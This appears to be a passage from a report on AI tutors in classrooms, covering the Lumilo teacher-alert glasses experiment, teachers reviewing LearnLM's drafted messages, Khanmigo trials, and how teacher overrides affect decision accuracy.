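In the Pair-Up trial, teachers used the software's suggestions in real lessons, but the researchers had no comparison group and did not measure learning. An earlier experiment at Carnegie Mellon, which included both a comparison group and a measure of learning, tested Lumilo, the smart glasses whose alert led a teacher to the student with the break-up. Students whose teachers wore the glasses learned more than students in ordinary lessons with the same AI tutor, and the teachers gave more of their time to students who had started with low scores. However, more than half of the learning gain also appeared when the glasses displayed no flags.

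### What the teacher saw

Lumilo runs on the Microsoft HoloLens, a headset that adds images to the wearer's view. It shows an icon above each student's head that only the teacher can see. According to The Hechinger Report, a "Zzz" appeared over a student who had done nothing for two minutes. Other alerts marked students who abused hints, used too few of them or kept getting answers wrong. A red question mark meant that a student seemed unlikely to master a skill without help from outside the software.

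When the teacher selected an icon, the glasses displayed the skills the student was struggling with and examples of recent errors on each. Holstein and Aleven report that teachers often used these examples to second-guess the software's diagnosis. The designers chose glasses because teachers learn a lot from students' faces and body language, which they would miss while looking at a tablet.

The designers adjusted the flags extensively before testing whether they helped students. They replayed recorded lessons on the computers in an empty classroom while a teacher wearing the glasses walked from desk to desk and acted out what they would do. If an alert seemed too sensitive, a researcher could change its settings on the spot. In four pilot studies that followed, with 14 teachers and 304 students, the researchers tracked where teachers spent their time and revised the design until it seemed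 to direct teachers to the students who most needed them. A commercial dashboard developed without this process may work less well.

The student with the break-up had been idle for more than five minutes and was playing online games when the teacher came over. In another lesson, an alert flagged a student for possible hint abuse, which the teacher also thought was out of character. The student turned out to be colour-blind. The tutor marked right answers in green and wrong ones in red, so the student couldn't tell them apart and relied on hints.

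### Three versions of the lesson

The experiment involved 343 middle-school students in 18 classes with eight teachers. All the teachers had taught mathematics at this level for at least five years and had used AI tutors before. Students took a 15-minute test on linear equations, worked with the equation tutor Lynnette for two lessons while their teacher helped them, and then took another 15-minute test. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to three conditions:

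| Condition | What the teacher could do |
|---|---|
| No glasses | Walk around and look over students' shoulders, as usual |
| Plain glasses | Also view any student's screen from across the room |
| Full glasses | Also see flags above students' heads, and details of their skills and errors |

Students might work harder just because their teacher was wearing a strange headset and could read their screens from a distance. The researchers included the plain glasses to separate this effect from that of the flags. Students in the plain-glasses classes saw much the same headset, and their teachers could view screens in the same way, so any further gain with the full glasses would come from the flags and the details behind them.

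The researchers excluded 57 students who had missed at least one day and analysed the other 286. Students learned more with the full glasses than with either the plain glasses or no glasses. Holstein and Aleven report these differences without effect sizes, but according to The Hechinger Report, the plain glasses alone produced more than half of the gain over ordinary lessons, which leaves less than half for the flags.

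The researchers randomised classes within each teacher's timetable, which reduces the risk that one condition had better teachers. But each condition had only about six classes, too few for all eight teachers to teach under all three conditions, so some of the comparison is still between different teachers. With so few classes, one unusually good or disrupted class could also noticeably shift a condition's average. The results exclude one student in six because of absence. If students who were often absent also tended to struggle, the results are less informative about the students whom flags are supposed to help most.

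### The effect of being watched

Students gamed the system less when their teacher wore the plain glasses, according to Tes (2018), a British education magazine. It quotes the researchers as suggesting that the benefit "may be due to a motivational effect", because students knew the teacher was monitoring their work.

Holstein told The Hechinger Report that he expected these gains to fade as the novelty wore off. He also advised schools not to use the result as a reason to monitor students more, and did not want to encourage "the feeling of being policed by the teacher". Students in the interviews about flags had raised a similar objection to alerts about misbehaviour.

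Being watched may not explain the whole effect of the plain glasses, because a teacher could also use them to read a screen across the room, notice a mistake and go over to help. To separate the effect of this help from the motivation of being watched, the researchers would have needed another group of teachers wearing a headset that displayed nothing.

A school that tests a dashboard by comparing classes that use it with ordinary lessons will attribute the effect of being watched to the flags. For a fairer comparison, the school could give the other classes a version that displays students' screens but has no flags. Even then, teachers might pay more attention to flags in the first week than in the tenth.

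### Where the teachers' time went

The glasses also recorded how close the teacher was to each student. With the full glasses, teachers spent much more of their time with students who had scored low on the first test than in the other two conditions. Those students improved more than similar students in the other conditions, while students who had scored high did about as well in all three. With the plain glasses or none, students who started ahead tended to gain more from the tutor. The full glasses weakened this tendency, so the gap between stronger and weaker students was narrower at the end.

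Teachers in ordinary lessons may already intend to divide their time this way. In an earlier study, the researchers observed four teachers in seven classes that used Lynnette without any tool for the teacher. The teachers said they tried to give most of their time to students they expected to struggle, but the researchers found no significant relationship between the time a student received and the student's scores before or after the lessons.

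In the replayed lessons, six teachers wearing the glasses spent more time at the desks of "students" who had learned least in the original lesson. Since these were recordings, the teachers' visits could not have influenced the scores. The flags therefore helped teachers find students who had done badly with the help available at the time.

In the pilot lessons, teachers spent an average of about 24 seconds with a student per visit, though they often came back. Many asked a question such as "So what should you do next?" or offered encouragement, rather than explaining any mathematics.

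False alarms take much less of a teacher's time when visits are short. In the earlier example of alert thresholds, the lenient setting flagged 11 of 30 students. Visiting them all would take 55 minutes at five minutes each, but less than five minutes at 24 seconds each. A teacher who can usually get a student moving with one question might reasonably prefer the lenient setting, while the strict setting makes more sense if most flagged students need a long explanation.

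The experiment doesn't fully explain why the flags helped. Teachers may have spent more time with the students who needed it, but the researchers randomly assigned the glasses, not the time teachers spent with each student, so the experiment can't show how much that time mattered. The details about errors may also have helped teachers say something more useful when they arrived. Data from ten classrooms give some support to this second explanation, because students' learning gains were more closely associated with how much teachers looked at the detailed information than with teachers' gaze or visits. This is only a correlation, and both explanations could be true.

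### Which students teachers help over a year

Jin and colleagues' 2025 analysis covered a school year in 15 classes using MATHia, rather than two lessons with a new headset. Teachers already knew their dashboard, LiveLab, which displayed students' progress and showed who was idle. The results therefore describe teaching with a simple flag and are not a baseline for teaching without a tool.

The researchers divided lessons into 15-minute periods. For each period, they checked whether a student had been idle, misused the software, struggled or done well, and whether the teacher had marked the student as helped. They also checked which students requested hints from the software. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means a label, such as "idle", was associated with higher odds of getting help or requesting a hint. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

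| Student's label | Odds ratio for help from the teacher | Odds ratio for requesting a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 3.26 (1.42–7.50) | 0.93 (0.62–1.38) |
| Misuse | 0.79 (0.28–2.23) | 1.11 (0.75–1.64) |
| Struggle | 0.78 (0.22–2.75) | 2.46 (1.37–4.43) |
| Doing well | 0.81 (0.32–2.02) | 1.11 (0.79–1.56) |

Idle students had more than three times the odds of getting help, while the other labels had no clear association with it. Jin and colleagues conclude that teachers may respond more to visible disengagement than to difficulty with the mathematics. Earlier research on a different tutor also found that teachers' decisions were most closely associated with idleness, possibly because idle students often need only encouragement or a technical fix and so can be helped quickly.

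But the evidence that teachers overlook struggling students is weaker than the evidence that they visit idle ones. The interval for struggling students runs from 0.22 to 2.75, so their odds of getting help could have been much lower than other students' or more than twice as high. Students who requested hints from the software had 1.7 times the odds of getting help from the teacher, so teachers did reach some students who wanted help.

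The order of events is also uncertain. The software labels a student as idle if they talk to the teacher for two minutes without touching the computer, so a visit could cause the idleness recorded in the same 15-minute period. This would rarely happen if visits lasted 24 seconds, but teachers may have been more likely to record longer ones.

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that teachers could see who was idle and may have been following the dashboard. If so, flags do influence whom teachers help, but a flag that is easy to compute can draw attention away from students who need more help. Dashboard designers would then need to choose carefully which flags to display most prominently.

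Teachers were more likely to help when several students were idle, struggling or misusing the software at the same time. In those periods, a student's idleness seemed less strongly associated with getting help, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance. Busy teachers may have relied more on signals that the software did not record, such as raised hands.

Over the year, students' initial proficiency was not significantly associated with how likely they were to get help. With the full version of Lumilo, by contrast, teachers spent more time with students who had started with low scores. Students who learned faster in the software were slightly more likely to get help (correlation 0.125). Visits may have helped them learn, or teachers may have preferred to visit students who responded well.

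### Helping the same students again

*Sticky Help, Bounded Effects* (Jin, Jackson and colleagues, 2026), the study NC State announced in April 2026, examined repeated help from one lesson to the next. The researchers first interviewed nine mathematics teachers, who wanted to distribute their attention fairly and avoid spending too much time on the same students. One said a student who had already received help twice would probably need one-on-one help later, outside the lesson.

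For the second part, the researchers reused the 2025 data but left out one class from outside the United States, so the results from the remaining 339 students in 14 classes are not independent of the earlier analysis. The nine interviewees may not have taught those classes, so the study can't show that individual teachers failed to do what they said.

Teachers marked students as helped in 6.8% of sessions if the student had earlier recorded help and in 2.6% if not, so the odds were about 2.7 times as high for previously helped students. After the researchers accounted for idleness, class size and stable differences between students and classes, the odds were only 1.32 times as high. Most of the raw difference may therefore come from the students and their situation, but previously helped students were still somewhat more likely to be marked as helped again.

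Students who were idle in one session were slightly less likely to get help in the next. The researchers suggest that teachers treat idleness as a passing problem but check again on students they have helped. They also mention simpler explanations, for example that some students regularly struggle, ask for help more often or sit where the teacher tends to walk.

The records are too sparse to settle this. Teachers marked a student as helped in only 364 of 9,565 student sessions. With about 16 students in a typical lesson, that is fewer than one recorded visit per lesson, though a teacher walking around the room would normally make many more. Some teachers may have used the button mainly for students they wanted to follow up with. Their shorter visits to everyone else would then be missing, which could make help look more repetitive than it was.

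Jin and colleagues propose dashboards that list students whom the teacher has rarely visited, or that discourage repeated visits with a soft limit. Teachers can ignore the list if they have a good reason, but a limit could undo what made Lumilo useful, because teachers using it concentrated on students who had started with low scores and often returned to the same student during a lesson.

Repeatedly helping the same students is unfair if every student should get the same amount of time. But if time should depend on need, a teacher may be right to visit one student six times and another not at all. The researchers don't claim that the pattern is unfair, and suggest giving teachers a record of their visits so they can judge for themselves.

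### Does the benefit last?

Students who got help in a session tended to acquire more skills during it, though the correlation was weak (about 0.13). Help in one session did not predict how many new skills they acquired in the next. This could mean that teachers solve the immediate problem without changing how the student works, or that they give away too many answers. Teachers also tend to help students who are having difficulty, and those students might have learned less in the next session whatever the teacher did.

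The way the researchers measured learning makes this null result hard to interpret. They counted a skill as acquired when a statistical model first gave the student at least an 80% chance of answering correctly. The model calculates this chance from the student's general level, the difficulty of the skill and the number of times the student has practised it:

log-odds of a right answer = student's level + ease of the skill + 0.0092 × number of practice opportunities

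The student's level is fixed for the whole year, so the estimate for a given skill rises only with practice, and by the same small amount whether the answer is right or wrong. Going from 70% to 80% would take almost 60 practice opportunities. If a teacher's visit suddenly made a student understand negative slopes, the estimate for that skill would hardly change. The measure mostly reflects how many new skills the student reaches, so it could miss such a lasting benefit.

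Lumilo's outcome measure was better because students took separate tests on linear equations before and after working with the tutor. But the second test came at the end of the two lessons, so the experiment doesn't show whether they still remembered more a month later.

### From flags to overrides

Lumilo's success is evidence that flags help, but only indirect evidence that overrides do. The glasses showed teachers information about students without recommending an action, so teachers had no suggestion to accept or reject. They could ignore a flag or disagree with the diagnosis behind it, but the experiment compared whole versions of the glasses and did not test whether doing so led to better results than following every flag would have.

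*AIED's Unfinished Mission* (2026) describes hypothetical software that would ask the teacher questions such as "Was Frank distracted in class?" and use the answers to refine its estimate of the student. The teacher's knowledge would then improve later flags, whereas teachers using Lumilo could apply their knowledge only to their own decisions.

Lumilo's flags were based on a reliable record because Lynnette marks each step as right or wrong. A tutor that uses a language model to judge free text produces a less reliable record, so Lumilo's results would apply to it only if its flags were about as accurate.

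### Attempts to repeat the result

Holstein had planned a large national study of the glasses but, according to The Hechinger Report, had to postpone it when schools closed for the coronavirus pandemic. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon are now developing a successor, Lumilo 2, with a grant of about $2 million from the Institute of Education Sciences (IES), the research arm of the US Department of Education. IES's *Effects of Mixed-Reality, Real-Time Analytics Teacher Tools on Teachers and Student Learning* (2024) describes plans for pilots and two randomised experiments in about 60 middle-school classes. The grant runs until June 2027.

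In one experiment, some teachers will get live information about their students, while others will get information that does not update during the lesson. In the other, all teachers will get live information, but only some will also get recommendations about whom to help and how. The second experiment comes closer to testing overrides, because some teachers will have recommendations they can reject.

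Neither experiment includes classes without a tool, so they won't directly repeat the original comparison between flags and ordinary lessons. Even if live information proves no better than static information, both might still be better than none. The project is also not fully independent of the earlier work, because Vincent Aleven, who helped develop the original glasses, leads it, and the same grant paid for both analyses of the MATHia data.

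Research on other dashboards offers some evidence that they influence whom teachers help. Jin, Jackson and colleagues cite classroom studies in which dashboards led teachers to distribute feedback more evenly among students at different levels. Kasepalu, Chejara and colleagues (2023) observed and interviewed 24 teachers to compare a dashboard that only displayed information with one that also raised alerts and suggested what to do. The study compared the teachers' awareness and actions while students discussed and wrote in groups, without an AI tutor.

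Such studies are difficult to combine into an overall estimate of how much students learn. In a webinar, the Society for Learning Analytics Research (SoLAR, 2025) presented a review of the evidence on whether dashboards in general affect students' performance, participation, motivation and attitudes. The reviewers found very few studies with similar designs and enough statistical information for a meta-analysis, so they mostly described the results one by one.

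In July 2026, *AIED's Unfinished Mission* still cited the original Lumilo experiment to support the claim that timely help from teachers produces measurable learning gains. A direct replication would need to keep the plain glasses as a control, last at least a term and test students again some weeks later. It would be more convincing if a different team ran it with a tutor the Lumilo researchers had not built.

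## What do human supervisors change in a generative AI tutor's messages?

Lumilo's glasses helped teachers choose which students to visit, but gave them no control over what the tutor told students. This matters little with an older tutor like Lynnette, because developers can check its rules and hints in advance. A tutor built on a language model writes new messages each time, so developers can't check them beforehand. In a 2025 UK trial, experienced teachers read every message from such a tutor before it reached a student, and the platform recorded what they changed.

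### Seventeen tutors and 3,617 drafts

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by the LearnLM Team at Google and the education company Eedi, describes seven weeks of mathematics lessons at five secondary schools. The 165 students, aged 13 to 15, used Eedi's platform for an hour a week. Its questions are multiple choice, and each wrong option corresponds to a common misconception, so a student's wrong answer suggests which misconception they hold.

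The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to receive a short pre-written hint whenever they got the first question of a unit wrong. The other 74 entered a text chat instead. For each chat, the platform randomly chose whether a human tutor wrote the messages or LearnLM drafted them. LearnLM was a version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash with extra training for teaching. The 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, worked in both kinds of chat. Throughout the trial, tutors had to approve, edit or replace each message LearnLM drafted before sending it, and were supposed to revise it until they were happy to send it as their own.

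Each request to LearnLM included the question, the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misconception. LearnLM was instructed to pose as a human tutor with a first name and to write short Socratic messages, which use questions to help students find their own mistake without giving the answer. When students consented to the trial, they were told that their tutors might use AI, but the chat looked the same whether or not LearnLM was drafting the messages.

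### What the tutors changed

Tutors sent 2,691 of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts, or 74.4%, without any edits. If we add the drafts in which they changed only one or two characters, usually an emoji, the share rises to 76.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro made a first attempt at sorting the 926 edits and rewrites by purpose, and researchers and two tutors then checked its work. Three purposes cover nearly all of them:

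| Main purpose | Share of edits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pacing | 44.3% | The draft asked a student with the right answer to explain it; the tutor gave the explanation |
| Clarity | 33.6% | The draft asked what subtracting 0 from 20 meant; the tutor asked how many students were in the class |
| Tone | 19.5% | "Okay" became "Great" |

All five tutors the researchers interviewed said LearnLM kept asking questions for too long. One imitated a typical student's reaction: "No, I've got it. I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?" In Eedi's *AI in Education #7*, Bibi Groot, who co-led the trial, says the larger edits mostly came at the end of chats, when a tutor could tell the student was ready to return to the lesson.

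LearnLM's instructions may have caused part of this problem. When a student gave the right answer, the instructions allowed the model either to end the chat or to "dig deeper" in case the student was guessing. Digging deeper can be useful because a student who rules out one wrong option and guesses among the other three will be right a third of the time. But clearer instructions about when to stop might have made many of the roughly 410 pacing edits unnecessary.

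Tutors also made messages more personal. One liked to greet students she had helped before, which LearnLM couldn't do because it received no record of earlier chats. Another thought that LearnLM's emojis seemed fake and that students noticed.

The size of an edit is a poor guide to its importance. The median edit changed 59 characters, which the LearnLM Team describes as just a few words. But most messages were a line or two long, so changing 59 characters could rewrite the whole question. One draft stated that the student thought the highest common factor of 6 and 9 was 2, and the tutor corrected the 2 to a 3. That edit changed one character, so the 76.4% includes it along with the deleted emojis.

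This was one of five drafts with factual errors. Of the other four, one contained a Chinese word, one gave the wrong number of items, and two misstated the answer the student had chosen. Five in 3,617 drafts is about 0.1%, and the review found no harmful content. However, the tutors looked for errors only among the drafts they had edited or rewritten. The count therefore excludes any wrong messages they approved during lessons, and the true number may be higher.

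The researchers could check this by having a second reader mark a large random sample of the approved drafts. If that reader found no errors in 300 drafts, the error rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%, which would mean about 27 errors among the 2,691.

### What the students learned

The researchers measured whether students got the same question right on a second try, whether they got any later question in the unit right, and whether they got the first question of the next unit right. The brackets contain 95% credible intervals, which have a 95% probability of containing the true rate under the researchers' statistical model.

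| Outcome | Pre-written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on second try | 65.4% (63.8–66.9) | 91.2% (88.5–93.6) | 93.0% (90.4–95.3) |
| Any later question in the unit right | 86.8% (85.7–88.0) | 94.9% (92.6–96.8) | 95.4% (93.1–97.1) |
| First question of next unit right | 56.2% (54.2–58.2) | 60.7% (55.8–65.4) | 66.2% (61.1–71.2) |

LearnLM and the human tutors did about equally well within a unit. The most widely reported result is LearnLM's advantage of 5.5 percentage points on the next unit, which covered a new topic. The interval for that advantage, −1.4 to 12.4 points, includes zero. The researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that supervised LearnLM was better.

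The estimate includes only chats after which the student started the next unit on the same day. Students did so after 328 of the 467 LearnLM chats (70%) and 376 of the 504 human ones (75%). The gap may be due to chance, but if slower students more often ran out of time after a LearnLM chat, excluding them would make LearnLM look better. The next unit also came soon after the chat, so the result is weak evidence of what students remembered a month later.

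Chats did much better than hints, though this comparison is less reliable. Students who canceled a chat before it began got a hint instead, and the researchers counted them in the hint group. That group may therefore include some of the least patient students.

Groot attributes the advantage on new topics to LearnLM getting students to reflect on their own reasoning, while human tutors tended to find the misconception and fix it as fast as possible. If so, the tutors' most common edits may have removed some of what made LearnLM effective. But those edits may also have improved LearnLM's results by keeping frustrated students from giving up. Researchers can't separate these effects using the trial because tutors chose which drafts to change and no student was assigned to LearnLM without tutor editing. They could find out by sending the original draft in a random half of the cases where a tutor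 objects only to the pacing.

The tutors may also have changed how they teach. Three of the five interviewees said they had learned from the drafts, for example to ask students why they chose an answer. If they asked such questions when tutoring alone, the difference between chats with and without drafts would have shrunk.

Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* compares LearnLM with Tutor CoPilot, which gives a human tutor three suggestions. Tutors using Tutor CoPilot can ignore the suggestions and write their own message, whereas LearnLM's supervisors always started from a draft. Tutor CoPilot raised students' mastery of topics by four percentage points.

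### What reviewing fewer messages would save and risk

Because tutors reviewed every message, the trial did not test a system that flags only some of them, but it does provide numbers for a rough estimate. After the trial, six tutors chatted with six colleagues who played students, with a new chat starting every minute until the tutor couldn't keep up. Tutors working alone handled 2.3 chats at once, each lasting 3.9 minutes, or about 35 an hour. When they supervised LearnLM, they handled 3.5 at once, each lasting 5.1 minutes, or about 41 an hour. The estimated cost of a chat fell from £0.997 to £0.861, including less than half a penny for the model.

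Approving every message therefore let each tutor handle only 16% more chats, and nearly all the cost was still the tutor's time. It also left tutors little time to think. If each of the roughly eight turns in a typical trial chat needed a draft, a tutor supervising 41 chats an hour would have an average of 11 seconds per draft, including the ones that needed rewriting. At the trial's error rate, the tutor would see a factual error like the five above only about once every two hours, which makes it easy to stop looking for them.

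At 41 chats an hour, each chat takes 87 seconds of a tutor's time. The LearnLM Team does not report how tutors split this time between approving and editing drafts. If an approval takes 5 seconds and an edit takes 28, six approvals and two edits take about 87 seconds. The table applies these assumed times to all 3,617 drafts. The third row uses the stuck-student detector from the earlier example, which catches 80% of real cases and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

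| Drafts the tutor reviews | Number reviewed | Drafts a tutor would have changed that reach students unchanged | Tutor time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,617 | 0 | 10.9 hours |
| Exactly those that need a change | 926 | 0 | 7.2 hours |
| Those a realistic detector flags | 1,010 | 185 | 6.1 hours |
| A random quarter | 904 | about 695 | 2.7 hours |

On these assumptions, even perfect flagging saves only a third of the tutor's time, because editing takes most of it. If approvals took 10 seconds and edits about 14, perfect flagging would save two-thirds. Anyone planning to review fewer messages would first need to time approvals and edits separately. The realistic detector saves slightly more time than the perfect one, but only because the tutor doesn't fix the 185 drafts that the detector misses.

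Most of those 185 messages would do little harm. They might contain one question too many or an emoji that annoys the student. On average, one of the five factual errors would also get through if they were as easy to detect as other problems, but they may be harder. The draft that misstated a student's answer as "certain" when it was "impossible" was as fluent as any other.

Recurring edits could also justify changing the software. A rule that returns students to the lesson after one good explanation would need no reviewer. Reviewers could then focus on messages flagged for frustration, confusion or possible errors.

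Groot says that Eedi intends to move toward letting the AI run independently and alerting a human moderator when a chat goes off track. This would save the most time in chats that need no help. But a moderator who joins a chat halfway through has to read it first, so each intervention would take longer than an edit did in the trial. Eedi would also have to rewrite some of LearnLM's instructions. Those instructions included a reply telling rude students that they were speaking to a real person. This was partly true when a tutor approved every message, but it would be false in a chat that no person was reading.

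### The larger trials

In 2026, Eedi and Google DeepMind began a second UK trial that tests whether a tutor does better if it knows more about the student. According to Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), each student stays in one of four groups for the whole trial:

| Group | Planned number of students | Response to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Static content | 225 | Explanations and practice, no chat |
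| AI tutor | 375 | Chat based on the question, the answer and the misconception |
| AI tutor with student history | 375 | The same, plus past performance, earlier misconceptions and place in the curriculum |
| Human tutor | 225 | Chat without AI |

The trial's main outcome is an independent standardised test, which measures lasting learning better than the next question in a quiz does. By the time Eedi published *Launched*, the trial had grown to 1,525 students in ten schools and was due to last 12 weeks. A human tutor reviews every message in both AI groups, so this trial won't test selective flagging either.

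Tutors made some edits because LearnLM treated every student as new, and giving the model a student's history might reduce these edits. However, Groot says the AI receives information about what students know but not their name, age, gender or ethnicity. One reason is a Stanford study in which a writing tool gave Black students more praise and softer feedback when it had demographic data. A tutor who wants to greet a returning student by name would still have to add that to the message.

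Eedi Labs calculated that, with 1,200 students, the trial would have a 59% chance of detecting a benefit from the student's history of 0.1 standard deviations, and a 99% chance of detecting one of 0.2. So there could be a small benefit even if the trial shows no clear difference. Eedi expected to publish the results by September 2026, but none had appeared by early December.

In *Bridging the Gap*, Goel (2026) registered a still larger trial, run from Harvard University, with about 15,000 students in 28 UK schools for the school year that began in September 2026. The AI tutor opens a chat after a wrong answer, and a live human tutor joins if the student asks for help, which comes closer to handover. The researchers randomly chose which year groups would use the platform, and the others continue as usual. There are no results yet.

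In that trial, students decide when they need a person, which avoids flags they don't want. But this arrangement, like the early tutors, may miss students who need help and don't ask for it. A record of which students call the human tutor would be as useful as the test scores. The trial may also fail to detect a modest benefit, because it can reliably detect only effects of at least roughly 0.17 to 0.24 standard deviations.

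Eedi's first US trial includes human supervision of its AI tutor. Eedi's *Announcing the first US RCT of our constrained AI Tutor with Accelerate* (2026) describes the trial as a year-long evaluation in two school districts with at least 500 students. As their organisers describe them, none of the three trials randomly varies how many messages a person reviews.

### Khanmigo, with no one approving messages

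Trials in US schools are recent. In November, Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counted 52 studies that could estimate the effects of generative AI in education, up from 20 in March. Five of the new studies tested tools for students in US schools; the March review had found none that did.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports the longest school trial of a generative tutor whose messages did not need human approval. The trial followed 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, for two years. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy's practice software and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in daily remedial mathematics sessions. The other grades had their usual remedial lessons, often with other practice software. Khanmigo asked guiding questions and withheld answers, much like LearnLM, but its messages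 went straight to students. Teachers could follow students' progress on a dashboard.

Students in the chosen grades gained about 1.3 percentile ranks more per term on a standardised test, or roughly 0.06 standard deviations over a school year. In the second year, when students practised more, the estimated effect was 0.08 standard deviations, and 0.14 for students who took part for that whole year. Earlier research would predict similar gains from the same hours of Khan Academy practice without an AI tutor, so the trial gives no clear evidence that Khanmigo itself added anything.

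One likely reason is that students rarely used it. In the second year, 96% of the 563 students with detailed records wrote to Khanmigo at least once. But the median student wrote to it on only a third of practice days, and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Of the messages students sent:

- 39% were short answers to Khanmigo's questions, with no explanation
- 24% were clicks on suggested prompts
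- 15% contained a mathematical question or some reasoning
- 13% were low-effort replies, such as "idk" or a demand for the answer
- 9% were off-task, such as a request for a joke

Some of the students' low-effort replies seem to show the frustration that LearnLM's tutors tried to prevent. In one exchange, a student told Khanmigo to just give the answer because they had already got the question wrong and saw no point in trying again. A supervisor might have shortened the questioning at that point. But the researchers classified what students wrote, not the quality of Khanmigo's replies, so we can't tell how many a supervisor would have changed.

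We also can't attribute the difference between the UK and Tennessee results to message approval. The UK platform started a chat after a wrong answer, while students using Khanmigo mostly had to click to start one. Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically in January 2026, but Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students wrote. The studies also measured different outcomes, and a right answer a few minutes later is much easier to achieve than a gain on a standardised test.

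Reviewing messages would miss the most common problem in Tennessee: students made mistakes and sent no message. This happened in about 47,000 of the 56,362 exercise sessions with a mistake. Flagging every such session would be impractical, because a remedial group of six would produce about 11 flags a day. A teacher could use a flag that appears only after several mistakes without a message, which is similar to the older rules for detecting wheel-spinning.

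Unrestricted access to an AI tutor can also do harm. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* reports a trial with 2,379 undergraduates at a large US public university. Among sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and participation in the online learning system by 0.90. The students were adults studying many subjects, so the result may not carry over to a supervised mathematics lesson at school, but it is a reason to doubt that a tutor is harmless just because students can ignore it.

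The latest comparison with human tutors is less favourable to AI than the LearnLM trial. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that teaching mathematics with AI is fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition.

### Three months of reviewing chats

The tutors in the LearnLM trial mostly enjoyed supervising. One said she became disappointed when she got a chat without AI suggestions, and 14 of the 17 named supporting several students at once as the most useful feature. Groot mentions a small group of sceptics who worried about their future jobs. But the trial lasted only seven weeks, and tutors alternated between supervising and teaching.

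The eight German tutors who reviewed a statistics assistant's chats in Faas and colleagues' study had a worse experience. They called the repetitive work tiring, boring and tedious, and after six weeks seven of them were unsure whether their comments had any effect. One said the work felt time-consuming "for the wrong reasons", because a tutor's job was to help students, not to oversee an AI.

They were also unsure how the assistant should behave, because they had no clear standard. One tutor noticed that they had criticised something in one chat and its opposite in another. LearnLM's tutors had to make a similar judgement about how long to keep questioning a student who already had the right answer. If tutors judge this differently, their edits are an inconsistent guide for improving the model.

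In the ninth week, the researchers made six changes, five to the tutors' software and one to the assistant itself:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Filter chats, for example by length | Seven of the eight valued choosing what to review, though the work was still repetitive |
| Share chats with other tutors | Created a sense of community among the tutors |
| Receive comments on their reviews | Welcome, but tutors wanted them more often |
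| Save chats for later | Little needed, though one tutor used it to prepare discussions with colleagues |
| Send messages to students | Let tutors correct a mistake more directly, but students could not reply |
| Revise the assistant's instructions using the tutors' comments | Made the purpose of reviewing clearer, but happened only once |

After these changes, all but one of the tutors gave higher ratings for mastery, which covers how well they understood their task and its effects. It was still unclear whether each comment mattered, and the changes did little to connect tutors with the students. All but one rated the work as no more connected to other people than before, or less so. Faas and colleagues suggest that sharing chats may have made tutors more aware of what the work lacked. The ratings are weak evidence either way, because the study had only eight people, about three weeks of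 use and a busy end of term.

If tutors use the popular filter to choose the chats that interest them most, they may miss mistakes in duller ones. A course could let tutors choose some chats and assign them the rest at random. The random chats would also give a fairer estimate of how often the assistant makes mistakes.

Faas and colleagues argue that the people running the course have to decide what the assistant ought to do, and that better software cannot decide this for them. An interface also cannot make a comment matter if the assistant's instructions rarely change.

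The delay may explain much of the difference between the two groups of tutors. When a LearnLM tutor cut an unnecessary question, the student got the better message immediately, whereas the German tutors commented on chats that had already ended. Handover would let a reviewer help a student who was still in the chat, and the chats would probably be more varied, but nobody has yet studied this kind of reviewing over a full term.

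Supervisors may enjoy learning from an AI tutor, but this may also make their supervision less effective. Several of the German tutors liked learning from the assistant's answers, and LearnLM's tutors liked learning new ways to ask questions. Faas and colleagues warn that this can make reviewers' judgement depend on the system they are supposed to assess. A tutor who has adopted LearnLM's style of questioning may be slower to notice when a question is wrong for a particular student.

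## When does an override improve a decision, and when does it make it worse?

The tutors who supervised LearnLM changed about a quarter of its drafts, most often because of pacing, but the trial could not show how many of those changes helped the student. An override improves matters only if, in the cases the teacher overrides, the teacher is right more often than the system:

P(teacher is right | teacher overrides) > P(system is right | teacher overrides)

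A teacher who would make more mistakes than the software over a whole lesson can still improve on its decisions by overriding it only in the kinds of cases it handles poorly.

### Corrected and spoiled suggestions

Suppose an AI tutor makes 100 suggestions and 88 of them are right. After the teacher's overrides, the total is

Number right = 88 + wrong suggestions corrected − right suggestions spoiled

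A teacher who corrects 8 wrong suggestions and spoils 4 right ones reaches 92. A teacher who corrects 3 and spoils 9 falls to 82. Both have changed the outcome of 12 suggestions, so a school that logged only how often teachers override might see no difference between them. (Replacing one wrong suggestion with another leaves the total unchanged.)

The teacher whose accuracy falls to 82% overrides 25% of the wrong suggestions and only 10% of the right ones, which takes some skill. But there are more than seven right suggestions for every wrong one, so most of the overrides make the decision worse. To break even, a teacher has to be about 7.3 times as likely to override a wrong suggestion as a right one.

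A teacher will find it harder to improve on a more accurate tutor. The teacher who reached 92 corrected two-thirds of the tutor's wrong suggestions and changed 4.5% of the right ones to wrong ones. If an update makes the tutor right 97 times out of 100 and the teacher's rates stay the same, the teacher will correct 2 wrong suggestions but change about 4 right ones, leaving about 95 right. The teacher might override less, though, after seeing fewer mistakes.

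The count also weights all mistakes equally. If the three corrections each kept apart two students who would have fought, and the nine spoiled suggestions each left a student with a slightly worse exercise, the teacher who falls to 82 may have helped the class. With those numbers, the overrides are worthwhile if the average correction matters more than three times as much as the average spoiled suggestion.

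Many classroom decisions can't be marked right or wrong, so researchers mostly test overrides on tasks such as grading, where they can check whether the teacher or the AI was right. Knowing the student tends to matter least on these tasks.

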